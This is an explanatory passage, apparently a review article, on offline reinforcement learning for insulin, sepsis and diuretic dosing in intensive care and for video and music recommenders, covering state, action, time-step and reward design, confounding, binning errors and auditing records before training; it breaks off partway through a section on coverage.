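# Deploying offline reinforcement learning in medicine and recommender systems: barriers and safeguards

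## Learning a policy from records of past decisions

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making repeated decisions from a fixed set of records of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, adjusts its rule and acts again. In offline RL, engineers instead give the program records of decisions that doctors or earlier software made and what happened next, and nobody follows the new rule until the learning is over. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. Medical researchers have applied it to sepsis, mechanical ventilation and insulin dosing. Technology companies have applied it or closely related methods to recommender systems, which pick the next video, song or product a person sees.

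Hospitals and recommendation platforms turn to offline reinforcement learning because they keep enormous records of past decisions and cannot let a half-trained program experiment freely on people. They differ in most other respects, and those differences determine which safeguards each can use.

### The vocabulary, on two examples

The first example is an insulin drip used to control a critically ill patient's blood glucose in intensive care. Every few hours, sometimes more often, staff use a new glucose reading to decide whether to keep the rate, change it or stop the drip. Frost and Harris (2026) turned hospital records of such decisions into a public research dataset, *Insulin4RL*, with 376,310 decisions on 12,209 patients. The second example is an app that chooses which videos a user sees next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues,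 2018) describes such a system at YouTube.

The terms below follow a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* is the information the decision-maker has when deciding. For the insulin patient, Frost and Harris use up to 400 events from the previous seven days, drawn from 140 kinds of measurement, drug and personal detail. For the video user, the state is the history of what the app recommended and how the user responded, along with details such as the device and the time. An *action* is the option chosen, such as a new infusion rate or a particular video.

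The *reward* is the number that the policy is trained to maximize. Frost and Harris compute it from the next glucose reading, with heavy penalties for readings that are too low or too high; their dataset would also support a reward for survival at up to 28 days. For a video, the reward might be the seconds watched. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives each track in a music feed one point for a like, plus up to a tenth of a point for the share of it the user heard. One like is therefore worth ten tracks heard to the end. People have to choose this ratio, because the data doesn't determine it.

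A *trajectory* is one person's sequence of states, actions and rewards, for instance from the start of the drip to its removal, or from opening the app to closing it. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state. It may always pick the same action in a given state (at this reading, raise the rate by one unit an hour) or pick between actions with set probabilities (raise it nine times out of ten, otherwise wait). The *behaviour policy* is the way doctors or software chose actions while the records were being collected. The *candidate policy* is the newly learned one being evaluated.

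Training aims at the largest total reward over a trajectory, and *discounting* settles how much the later rewards count. Each further step multiplies a reward by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the total is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

How far ahead a policy looks depends on both the discount factor γ and what counts as a step. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret γ as the chance that the process continues after each step, so the policy looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9, or about ten tracks, and a like ten tracks from now counts for 0.35 of a like now. Frost and Harris use 0.95 in their standard set-up, or about 20 glucose checks; an average course of insulin in their data lasts 28 checks. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion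 Scale Short Video Recommender System*, also use 0.95, at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, but they discount once per visit to the app, so their policy looks ahead about 20 visits.

### Prediction, effect and policy

Three different tasks can sound alike at the bedside. Prediction means judging whether a patient's glucose will fall dangerously low tonight. Estimating the effect of one action means working out how much the next reading will change if the nurse raises the drip rate now instead of leaving it. Learning a policy means finding the rule that gives the best overall result when applied at every check until the drip comes out. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states that prediction, causal inference and decision have different targets and different tests, and that success at one does not establish success at another.

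A model that predicts risk well can still mislead about treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the figure to 8%, but that is not a reason for her to stop taking it. The likely explanation is that people who take this medication have had high blood pressure in the past, which itself raises the risk, and the model has no entry for that history. This is *confounding*, where a factor influences both the action and the outcome, so the two go together without one causing the other.

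A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively and most had done well. Sending these patients home because of their low scores would have deprived them of the treatment that had led to those good outcomes.

An analyst can test a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what happened to new patients, but no such test exists for an effect estimated from ordinary records. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) explain in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that an effect estimate rests on assumptions about what causes what, and metrics computed from the data cannot confirm those assumptions.

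Learning a policy requires accounting for time, because each action changes later states and the value of an early action depends on what the policy does afterwards. Raising a patient's insulin at 2 a.m. may be right only if someone checks again at 4 a.m. and lowers it. A sensational video may gain a minute of watching now but make the user less likely to return tomorrow. When these later effects don't matter, the problem reduces to a *contextual bandit*, in which the policy observes a state, acts once and receives a reward. Recommender teams often evaluate their policies this way. The simplification is convenient, but it misleads when one recommendation affects the response to the next, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*.

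Reinforcement learning aims to recommend actions, but it does not necessarily supply the causal knowledge this requires. Some writers present it as the cure for the limits of prediction. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the move from "what will happen?" to "what should be done?", which is a fair account of its aim. Hernán and colleagues contrast medicine with Go, where a program knows all the rules and can play as many games as needed to find out what a move leads to. An offline learner in a hospital knows only some of the rules and cannot test actions to see their effects, so it faces the difficulties of effect estimation at every decision along the trajectory.

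### Why trial and error is ruled out or limited

A program that learns by trial and error must sometimes try an action because its result is uncertain. In intensive care, that would mean giving a patient a dose that nobody believes is best. Levine and colleagues think clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and they rule out using a partly trained one.

In some medical research, however, a wrong action carries little danger, so the program can learn while people use it. Gazi and colleagues describe adaptive clinical trials, which shift new participants towards the treatments that have done better so far, and phone-based programmes such as HeartSteps, which decides whether to suggest that someone go for a walk. A badly timed suggestion causes brief annoyance, although someone who receives too many may delete the app.

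A recommender can experiment on users, within limits. Chen, Beutel and colleagues had many millions of videos to choose from and considered realistic simulation unworkable, so they could learn the reward for a video only by showing it to a real person. Each such trial uses up some of the user's patience. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how sparingly one platform, Kuaishou, ran such trials. For two weeks, randomly chosen videos were inserted into users' feeds without telling them. The resulting dataset has 1.19 million random videos and 322 million normal recommendations, or about one random video for every 270 normal recommendations.

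Platforms can also run an *A/B test*, a live experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new system. These tests give strong evidence, but they can be slow. When Cai and colleagues ran one, the effect on how often people opened the app took about 100 days to settle, at 0.45% above the older method. A team can run such a long test for a promising candidate, but not for each of the hundreds of variants that training produces, so even a company with millions of users to test on does most of its screening with old records.

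### What a fixed record leaves out

Each record of a past decision shows the outcome of the action taken, but not what the alternatives would have done. Suppose a hospital's files hold 1,000 moments when patients had the same high glucose reading, and the staff raised the insulin in 950 of them. For those 950, nobody knows what waiting would have done. The other 50 offer some evidence about waiting, but it may be misleading. The nurse may have waited because the patient's feeding was about to stop, which lowers the need for insulin, and may never have written that down. A program trained on these files could conclude that waiting works well in general.

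The example has two separate problems. The first is poor *coverage*, which means the records contain few examples of the action the candidate policy would take in the same situations. The second is confounding, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. With records from a million patients who had the same unrecorded reason for waiting, the estimate would be very precise but still wrong.

Levine and colleagues describe offline RL as answering "what if" questions. A new policy can improve on the behaviour policy only by departing from it, but each departure leads to states and actions with fewer precedents in the records. If a good treatment never appears in the records, a program that learns from them alone may be unable to discover it. Conservative training methods limit the departures but do not reveal why a doctor chose one dose over another, so Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder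 for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, does not accept them as certifying clinical safety.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under the behaviour policy to estimate how well the candidate policy would perform. An analyst can give extra weight to recorded trajectories that resemble what the candidate would have done, or can model how patients or users respond and test the candidate on the model. Many methods combine the two. Weighting leaves few usable records when the policies differ greatly, and a model is least reliable where it has the fewest examples. Both approaches depend on what the records contain, so Zhao advises treating agreement between methods only as a useful check. None of these methods measures whether a busy doctor would follow the advice. Yet Frost and Harris call off-policy evaluation the de facto standard for judging the safety and efficacy of medical policies,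 because clinical trials of them are so scarce.

### The two fields compared

Weighting requires the *propensity*, the behaviour policy's probability of choosing the recorded action. Doctors do not record it, and software often has not either, although it could. Chen, Beutel and colleagues could not log it at YouTube because recommendations came from several systems, some outside the team's control, so they trained a second model to estimate it. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) accompanies logs from two policies at the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN that do include propensities, which the researchers computed from the policies' own settings.

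| | Dosing a drug in intensive care | Choosing the next videos |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the past decisions? | Many doctors and nurses, partly on information missing from the record | Earlier software, often several systems at once; 15 policies in the data of Gao and colleagues |
| Did anyone save the probabilities? | No; analysts have to estimate them | Sometimes; ZOZOTOWN's are available, YouTube's were not |
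| How soon does the outcome appear? | The next glucose reading within hours, survival over days or weeks | Watch time at once, a return to the app after hours or days |
| How bad is one mistake? | Possibly fatal | Usually a skipped video; a poor policy repeats the mistake across many users |
| Is a live experiment easy? | No; it needs ethical justification and close supervision | Fairly easy for the platform, at some cost; rarely possible for outside researchers |
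| How many actions are there? | Few; 16 in the baseline models of Frost and Harris | Up to millions; 32 million videos in one month of Kuaishou data |

On balance, medicine has the harder problem, because its records contain less about the reasons for past decisions and there are fewer opportunities to test estimates by experiment. The particular difficulty for recommender systems is the number of actions, since most videos have almost no history with any given user. Designers can sometimes avoid this by having the policy control how videos are ranked instead of picking them directly. The policy of Cai and colleagues, for example, sets eight weights in a ranking formula.

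### The order of the work

A team begins by defining the decision: what information the policy will have, what actions it may take, when it acts and what counts as success. The team then audits the records for coverage and confounding. Zhao insists that the audit come before training, because a team that audits afterwards tends to report disqualifying gaps as mere limitations. After training, the team runs off-policy evaluation and tests whether the result holds under different assumptions. Recommender logs need their own scoring methods, and shared benchmarks let research groups compare results. In sepsis care, researchers can compare predictions from the records with the findings of randomised trials.

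Release is the last step and happens in stages. A hospital can start with *silent running*, in which the policy runs on live data but staff don't see its advice, then move to supervised use and a controlled trial. A platform can move to an A/B test much sooner. Both then have to keep monitoring the policy, because changes in patients and users, including those the policy causes, make current conditions differ from those it learned under.

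## Defining the decision: state, actions, timing and reward

A hospital database holds timestamps, lab values and doses, and a platform's log holds requests and clicks. Developers have to decide how to turn these records into states, actions, time steps and rewards, and different choices can produce different policies from the same data. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) warn that learned treatment policies are sensitive to subtle choices in study design. In their method, clinicians inspect individual patients' trajectories for unexpectedly aggressive recommendations so that the team can revise the design.

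### One decision or many

A sequential method is worth using only if an action changes something that matters to a later decision. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses such a problem. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete salt and water, and doctors use them when fluid collects in the lungs. Today's dose changes how much fluid the patient carries tomorrow, when the doctor must choose the next dose.

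A one-step method (the contextual bandit) is enough when the best action now would stay the same if somebody else made the later decisions. This can be true even when the outcome takes a long time to arrive. A surgeon who chooses once between two operations may not learn the result for a year, but a one-step method can use one-year survival as its reward. It also works for a shop that picks one banner for its login page, as long as today's banner doesn't affect the response to tomorrow's.

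Modeling the problem as a single decision is preferable where it suffices, because each added decision point leaves less evidence about the policy as a whole. Suppose a candidate policy names one action in each state, and doctors took that action 90% of the time, independently at each step. The share of recorded trajectories that agree with the policy throughout is 35% after 10 steps, 12% after 20 and 0.02% after 80.

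Even in a sequential problem, many decisions may need no advice. Lee and colleagues sorted patients' days into 60 states and had the policy defer to the doctor wherever the choice of action made little difference to the predicted outcome. It deferred in 36 states, recommended what most doctors already did in 22, and clearly departed from usual practice in 2.

### The state

The state must contain only information that the decision-maker could have had at the time. Mistakes are easy to make because databases often record when an event happened rather than when its details became available. If a blood sample is drawn at 5 a.m. and the result arrives at 7 a.m., the result should enter the state at 7. A diagnosis code that a clerk enters after discharge should not appear in any state from that stay. In a recommender log, "minutes watched this session" is a valid input only if it counts minutes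 up to the current request.

Lee and colleagues cut each hospital stay into windows that mostly ran from 6 a.m. to 6 a.m., because most ward rounds start soon after 6. The state for each day's decision uses only data from the previous window. This keeps later information out, but it also misses changes that prompt treatment later the same day. If a patient worsens at noon and gets a diuretic at 3 p.m., the record links the drug to the patient's condition the day before.

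The state also has to include any history that still matters, such as earlier treatment. A blood pressure of 110 means something different in a patient on no drugs than in one on a high dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) use a neural network to compress the history, made up of 38 measurements per time window and past actions, into 128 numbers. Lee and colleagues instead compress 243 features and group similar patient-days into clusters. Using fewer clusters puts more records in each, which makes the estimates more stable but also mixes patients whom a doctor would treat differently. The team tuned the number of clusters, trying between 20 and 160.

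Designers also need to decide how to represent missing measurements. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) carry the last measurement forward and add the time since staff took it, so the policy can treat a nine-hour-old lactate measurement differently from a recent one.

As one check, Lee and colleagues estimated doctors' behaviour from the clusters and compared the death rate it implied with the actual rate among a later year's patients. Both were 6.2%. A mismatch would have revealed a bad state definition or a change in practice, but a match is weaker evidence because a policy that closely copies the doctors' recorded behaviour gives nearly every trajectory the same weight. The estimate is then close to the observed rate whatever the states leave out.

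### The actions

What a doctor orders can differ from what the patient receives. The nurse may give the drug two hours late, the patient may refuse it, or someone may stop the pump for a scan. Lee and colleagues used administration records, so their action is whether the patient received a loop diuretic that day. A team could instead define the action as the order. The estimated effect would then include the usual delays and omissions, which will also occur if the hospital uses the policy to advise the people who write orders. Either definition can work, provided the team doesn't train on delivered doses and then assume that every recommended dose will be delivered.

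In recommender systems, similarly, an item placed on a page may never be viewed. An app may place ten videos in a feed, but the user scrolls past three and leaves. If the log records the other seven as rejected, the policy learns to avoid videos the user never saw. Dropping the unseen videos fixes this but leaves a subtler problem, because how far the user scrolls depends on the videos higher up. The log therefore needs to record each item's position and whether it appeared on the screen.

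Teams must also decide how finely to divide the options. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill ten ordered slots from a thousand videos, so teams usually define the action as a single item or, as Cai and colleagues did at Kuaishou, a few ranking weights. For sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs fail, researchers commonly use 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

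The grid groups different treatments together. Sun and Tang record the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window. With four-hour windows, their lowest non-zero fluid level covers everything from just above zero to 500 mL, and ten minutes at a high vasopressor dose counts the same as four hours at that dose. Their cut-points are clinically relevant doses. Tan and colleagues instead use quantiles of the doses in their data, so "level 3" would mean a different dose in a hospital that gives more fluid.

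### The time step

Many sepsis studies use four-hour steps largely out of habit. Komorowski and colleagues made this convention popular in 2018 with a sepsis policy called the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. To test whether the choice matters, they built the same pipeline with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using the same 18,377 intensive care stays.

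Policies trained at one- and two-hour steps were the most stable and the best overall, though the margins were small. On one-hour test data, the policies trained at one, two and eight hours scored 95.8, 96.3 and 93.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. The doctors scored 94.1 on the same scale, where 100 means that everyone survives. Finer steps in the test data also reduced the *effective sample size*, which is the number of equally weighted trajectories that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. For policies trained at one-hour steps, it was 341 on eight-hour test data and 48 on one-hour test data.

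All of these scores come from old records that were temporally resampled, meaning that irregular events were rewritten as if they had happened at fixed intervals. Such scores may be a poor way to judge the resampling itself. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tested this. It also reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had used resampled data. Of the other seven, only one explicitly modelled irregular timing. Only three of the 50 had tested their policy in a prospective trial on people.

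#### How averaging reverses cause and effect

Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 occasions when a high glucose reading preceded an increase in the insulin rate, typically by 14 minutes, and 2,049 when a low reading preceded a cut, typically by 8 minutes. They then applied *binning*, which replaces the values in each fixed time window with one average or total.

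Averaging a patient's data into two-hour bins can make the reading that prompted a treatment change look like its result. In an invented example, a patient's glucose at 9:00 is 8 mmol/L, which is within range, and insulin is running at 2 units an hour. Glucose has risen to 14 by 10:20, the nurse doubles the insulin rate to 4 at 10:35, and glucose is down to 12 by 11:30. For the 10:00 to 12:00 decision, the binned state is 8, the average of the window before. The action is 3.4 units an hour, a time-weighted average that nobody set. The next state is 13, the average of 14 and 12. The binned record therefore shows a patient with acceptable glucose receiving more insulin, followed by a rise in glucose.

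This happened to more than 70% of the reading-and-response pairs even with one-hour bins, and to a larger share with wider ones. Fixing it by taking the state from the same window as the action causes the opposite error, because the 11:30 reading, which already reflects the extra insulin, would be treated as information the decision was based on. Averaging also hid many dangerous highs and lows, since a 3 and a 9 average to a safe-looking 6.

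#### The simulated trial

To measure the harm, Frost and colleagues needed to let a policy act and observe the results, so they used two test environments. The first, a grid task called LavaGap, was a preliminary check. A program steers across a small board to a green square, earning 1 for arriving and 0 for falling into lava or running out of time. In the irregular version, each decision stays in force for a varying number of moves, from one to three.

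The second was the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The team used 30 virtual patients, 18 for training and 6 each for validation and testing. The simulator advances in ten-minute steps for up to 48 hours, and each chosen insulin rate lasts for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. To generate ten million steps of data, a program operating at roughly 70–80% of its best performance chose insulin rates in place of a clinician.

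The team made three kinds of training set from these data. The unprocessed version kept the real decision times. The interpolated version treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so one rate held for an hour became six choices of the same rate. The binned version averaged everything over two or four hours. They trained three methods on each version, with 50 runs per combination. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on them without straying far from the data.

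| Training data | Live performance with irregular timing | Prediction from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Best for both Q-learning methods, well above the simulated clinician | Reasonably accurate |
| Interpolated | Lower; only implicit Q-learning beat the clinician, modestly | Reasonably accurate |
| Two-hour bins | Lower again; no method beat the clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour bins | Below the clinician for every method; up to 60% worse than unprocessed | Far too high |

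The predictions came from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits a model of future reward under the candidate policy. For policies trained on binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's, but those policies actually performed no better than the clinician, and some performed worse. A team relying on these predictions could have taken a harmful policy into a human trial. The grid task gave very similar results for live performance.

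Frost and colleagues propose three mechanisms. First, binning creates sequences that never occurred, such as the reversed glucose rise above, and training finds actions that look excellent in them. FQE learns from the same false sequences, so it repeats the error. Second, interpolation trains the policy as if it could correct itself every ten minutes, so a strong dose meant to last ten minutes may run for two hours. Third, they suspect that splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve choices gives the policy twelve chances to enter a state that the data don't cover, where further mistakes become more likely. This would explain why policies trained on interpolated data did worse than expected even with a decision every ten minutes.

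#### Keeping the real intervals

The proposed remedy is the *semi-Markov* decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary and enters the calculation. In an ordinary method every step has the same discount. Here, if an action stays in force for Δt units of time, the training target for its value is

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where *r* is the discounted reward collected while the action was in force and *V(s′)* is the estimated value of the state at the next decision. With γ at 0.99 per ten minutes, as in the simulation, a decision one hour away has a discount of 0.94 and one two hours away has 0.89.

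*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) shows how any offline method that estimates values can be adapted to varying times between decisions, and applies this to dosing the blood thinner warfarin. On small or noisy datasets, an adapted method designed to discourage unfamiliar actions performed much better than two adapted methods without that restraint, so handling timing correctly doesn't replace the other safeguards.

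Binning may not do as much harm on a real ward as it did in the simulation. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual patients offer fewer measurements than real ones, so losing detail may matter more in the simulation. They drew the gaps between decisions at random, whereas a worried nurse checks sooner. They did not test methods that build an explicit model of the patient, and they studied irregularly timed decisions but not irregularly timed measurements. The gaps averaged about 65 minutes, so a four-hour bin merged three or four decisions, and binning should do less damage where decisions are rarer.

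A fixed time step needs a justification from practice. Lee and colleagues can justify a daily step because ward rounds happen daily. Clinicians adjust insulin and vasopressors without a fixed schedule, so moving from four-hour to one-hour bins reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. For a recommender, the natural step is usually the request or the visit, which the log already records.

### The reward

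*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) points out that medical records do not include the doctors' goals. Someone therefore has to define the goal as a numerical reward.

Survival is the least disputable choice of reward. Lee and colleagues give 100 points if the patient leaves hospital alive and −100 if the patient dies, assigned when the stay ends or on day eight, whichever comes first. Sun and Tang give 100 for survival and 0 for death. This small difference matters once rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.99, a death at step 2 scores −98 under the first scheme and a death at step 7 scores −93, so postponing a death that the policy cannot prevent raises its score, whereas both deaths score 0 under the second scheme.

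A reward based only on survival arrives once, at the end, and is nearly always the same. In Sun and Tang's data, 94% of patients lived. Researchers therefore add signs of the patient's condition during treatment. Tan and colleagues describe two common versions. One penalises organ failure at every step, using the SOFA score (a standard count of failing organs) and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The other subtracts NEWS2, a warning score built from vital signs. Both add a final reward for survival.

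Recommendation has a similar spread, from signals that come quickly to ones that mean more.

| Reward | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | End of stay or later | A survivor with new, permanent dialysis scores the same as one who walks home |
| SOFA and lactate | Every few hours | Better numbers may not mean a better recovery |
| NEWS2 | Every few hours | A drug can raise blood pressure while the infection continues |
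| Clicks | Seconds | A misleading title earns them too |
| Watch time | Minutes | Long videos score more, and so does autoplay in an empty room |
| Return visits | Hours to weeks | A notification can bring back someone who didn't enjoy the last visit |
| Survey answers | Days | Few users reply, and they may differ from the rest |

Most practical rewards combine several of these, and then the weights decide what the policy does. Consider an insulin decision with invented figures. Raising the rate leaves the patient with 2 hours of high glucose tonight and a 6% chance of a dangerous low. Leaving it alone means 5 hours of high glucose and a 1% chance of a low. The reward is −1 for each high hour and −*P* for a low, so the expected rewards are

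$$\text{raise: } -2 - 0.06P \qquad\qquad \text{leave: } -5 - 0.01P$$

When *P* is 50, raising the rate scores −5 and leaving it unchanged scores −5.5, so the policy raises it. When *P* is 100, the scores are −8 and −6, so the policy leaves the rate unchanged. The scores are equal when *P* is 60. Choosing *P* means deciding how many hours of high glucose are as bad as one dangerous low, which is a question for doctors and patients. According to *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design, *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes in weights can change a policy profoundly. A team should at least retrain with several plausible sets of weights and report the states where the recommended action changes.

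#### Reward design as research

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), argue that reward design is now the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data. Hospitals have no equivalent of a game's score, so researchers have to construct a reward, validate it and interpret it. Basu and colleagues want the field to benchmark and publish this work as a contribution rather than treat it as a detail of the method.

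The case for benchmarking rewards is good, because so much depends on a few coefficients, but it is hard to know what to benchmark them against. Off-policy evaluation needs one agreed reward, so it cannot rank two policies that optimise different ones. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020) offers a partial answer. Its method, tried on weaning patients from ventilators, accepts only rewards that lead to policies that perform close to past practice and can be evaluated with confidence from the records. This screens out reckless rewards but doesn't identify which of the remaining ones matches what patients need.

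#### Learning the reward from clinicians

Yu and colleagues instead inferred the reward from the doctors' recorded decisions, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would make those decisions look right. This method assumes the decisions were close to optimal, which would leave little to improve.

Tan and colleagues start from what doctors wrote afterwards. A language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients and scored each stay from 1 (a rapid death that may have been avoidable) to 5 (a good recovery). It also rated from 0 to 1 how much each summary revealed about sepsis care. A second, smaller network then learned to give a reward to every four-hour step, so that the steps of a better stay add up to more. If two stays have totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model takes the probability that the first was better to be

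$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. Training gives more weight to pairs with a wide score gap and informative summaries.

Three clinicians checked 150 summaries. Their agreement with the language model was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, nearly the same as their agreement with one another (0.92). The learned reward correlated better with days alive without organ support than a survival-only reward did (0.48 against 0.38), but slightly less well with death. The researchers then trained one policy per reward and checked whether patients did better when their doctors' decisions happened to match it. The policy trained on the learned reward looked about as good as the older ones for mortality, and better for organ support and recovery from shock. The pattern was weaker but still present in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

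Tan and colleagues note that these are associations. Patients whose doctors departed from the new policy received more fluid and vasopressors, but this is less impressive than it looks because the policy favours minimal treatment for less ill patients. A doctor who departs from it for those patients will usually give more, whether or not the extra does harm. The summaries are also biased, since doctors write them knowing how the stay ended, and the scores partly reflect how ill a patient was on arrival. The strongest result is the narrower finding that a language model can grade a written hospital course about as consistently as clinicians do.

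### Forbidden actions

Some actions should never happen, such as giving penicillin to a patient with a severe allergy to it or showing adult videos on a child's account. A large negative reward does not rule these actions out, because a large enough expected gain can outweigh it. Suppose survival earns 100 points and a dose above the pharmacy's limit loses 50. The policy will choose that dose whenever the estimated gain in the chance of survival is more than 50 percentage points. Doctors almost never gave such doses, so that estimate rests on almost no data and can be very wrong.

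A much larger penalty has no effect if the records contain no examples of the forbidden action, because the penalty never appears in training. If the records contain a few examples, the penalty can dominate the fitting and make it harder to distinguish ordinary doses whose rewards differ by only a point or two.

A hard rule avoids this by removing the action from the available options before the policy chooses. It is simple to implement, and Sun and Tang's training method does something similar with actions that doctors rarely took in a given state. But a safety rule needs a list of forbidden actions from clinicians, because how often doctors took an action doesn't establish whether it was right. The same list has to apply in training, evaluation and live use. Otherwise, training may assign a state a high value because of an action that the policy will never be allowed to take there.

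Only actions can be forbidden in this way. Bad outcomes such as low blood glucose can still happen, so they need penalties. Frost and colleagues' simulator subtracts 10,000 points, about 200 times the best reward for a ten-minute step, when glucose reaches an extreme. A hospital using such a penalty would still want a separate rule that blocks any increase in insulin when the last reading was low.

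## Auditing the records before training

Once a team has defined its states, actions and rewards, it can check whether the records are good enough to compare policies. The check needs only counts, a sample of raw files, and conversations with the people who made the decisions or wrote the logging code, so the team can do it before training a policy.

| Problem | Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
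| Unrecorded reasons for treating | Doctors name reasons that have no field; "never treat" scores well | Extract the reasons from notes or start recording them; failing that, drop the question |
| Rare actions | A handful of examples in a given state | Merge similar actions or leave that state to the doctor |
| Tests ordered out of worry | Death rates depend on whether a test exists, whatever its result | Put the presence and age of each test in the state |
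| Wrong or late treatment entries | Orders, charts and pump logs disagree | Use the source closest to delivery; measure the error rate on a sample |
| Changed practice | Doses or death rates jump at one date | Add the date to the state or keep only the later period |
| Lost patients | Many trajectories stop before the outcome | Trace the outcomes; model who leaves |
| Unseen items and page position | Clicks fall steeply down the page | Log views and positions; swap some positions at random |
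| Several recommenders in one log | The same item does better under one system | Save the system, its version and which users it served |
| Bots and logging faults | Impossible click rates; duplicate or missing events | Remove them by rules written before training |
| No saved propensities | Nobody can reconstruct why an item appeared | Log the probability at the moment of choice |

### Confounding

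Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are severely ill and 40% of them die, while 500 are mildly ill and 10% of them die. Doctors believe the drug works and give it to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
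| Everyone | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

In the bottom row a useless drug appears to double the death rate. Within each severity group the gap is zero. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) separates the average outcome among people who happened to receive an action from the outcome if someone assigned it. To estimate the outcome under assignment, an analyst weights each severity group *s* by its share of all patients:

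$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{death}\mid s,a)$$

The crude comparison weights each group by *P(s | a)*, its share of those who received action *a*, instead of by *P(s)*. With *P(s)* as the weight, the treated and untreated figures are both 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%.

If nobody recorded severity, only the bottom row would be available, with 170 deaths among the treated and 80 among the untreated. As shown above, a useless drug can produce these totals. A drug that kills 18 patients in every 100 would also produce them if the patients were all alike and doctors chose by tossing a coin. So would a drug that cut deaths from 48% to 41% among severe patients and from 8% to 6% among mild ones, if doctors still treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. No calculation on the totals can distinguish these cases. A policy trained on them would withhold the drug from everyone, even if it saves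 lives.

Adjusting for a rough record of severity removes only part of the false gap in death rates between treated and untreated patients. If the chart labels each patient correctly four times in five, whatever the treatment, then among patients labelled severe, 38% of the treated and 25% of the untreated die. Among those labelled mild, the figures are 25% and 12%. The false gap shrinks only from 18 points to 13. Clinical severity scores are also imperfect labels, so adjusting for one can't be relied on to remove the bias.

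Ji and colleagues point to signs of this in sepsis research, where a policy of giving no drugs has sometimes scored well against current practice on the same evaluation methods that researchers use to justify learned policies. Before training anything, an auditor can score a policy of never treating. If it scores very well for a treatment that doctors have good reason to use, the most likely explanation is that the state leaves out how ill the patients were.

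The audit starts with asking clinicians why they treat one patient and not another, then checking that the records have a field for each reason. Ji and colleagues describe a patient who died after doctors found advanced lung cancer. The model's state didn't include the diagnosis, and all five of the courses it simulated for him ended in survival. To keep later information out of those fields, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, moved any measurement taken after a dose into the next time window. If a reason can't be recovered, such as a doctor's intuition, an analyst can assume a limit on its influence and report a range of policy values, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Statistical tests for hidden confounding can come later, but they don't supply the missing information.

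### Coverage

A coverage table has a row for each state and a column for each action, and each cell gives the number of times that action was recorded in that state. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis policy, and found a state that occurred 632 times in the training data and in which patients had mostly normal readings.

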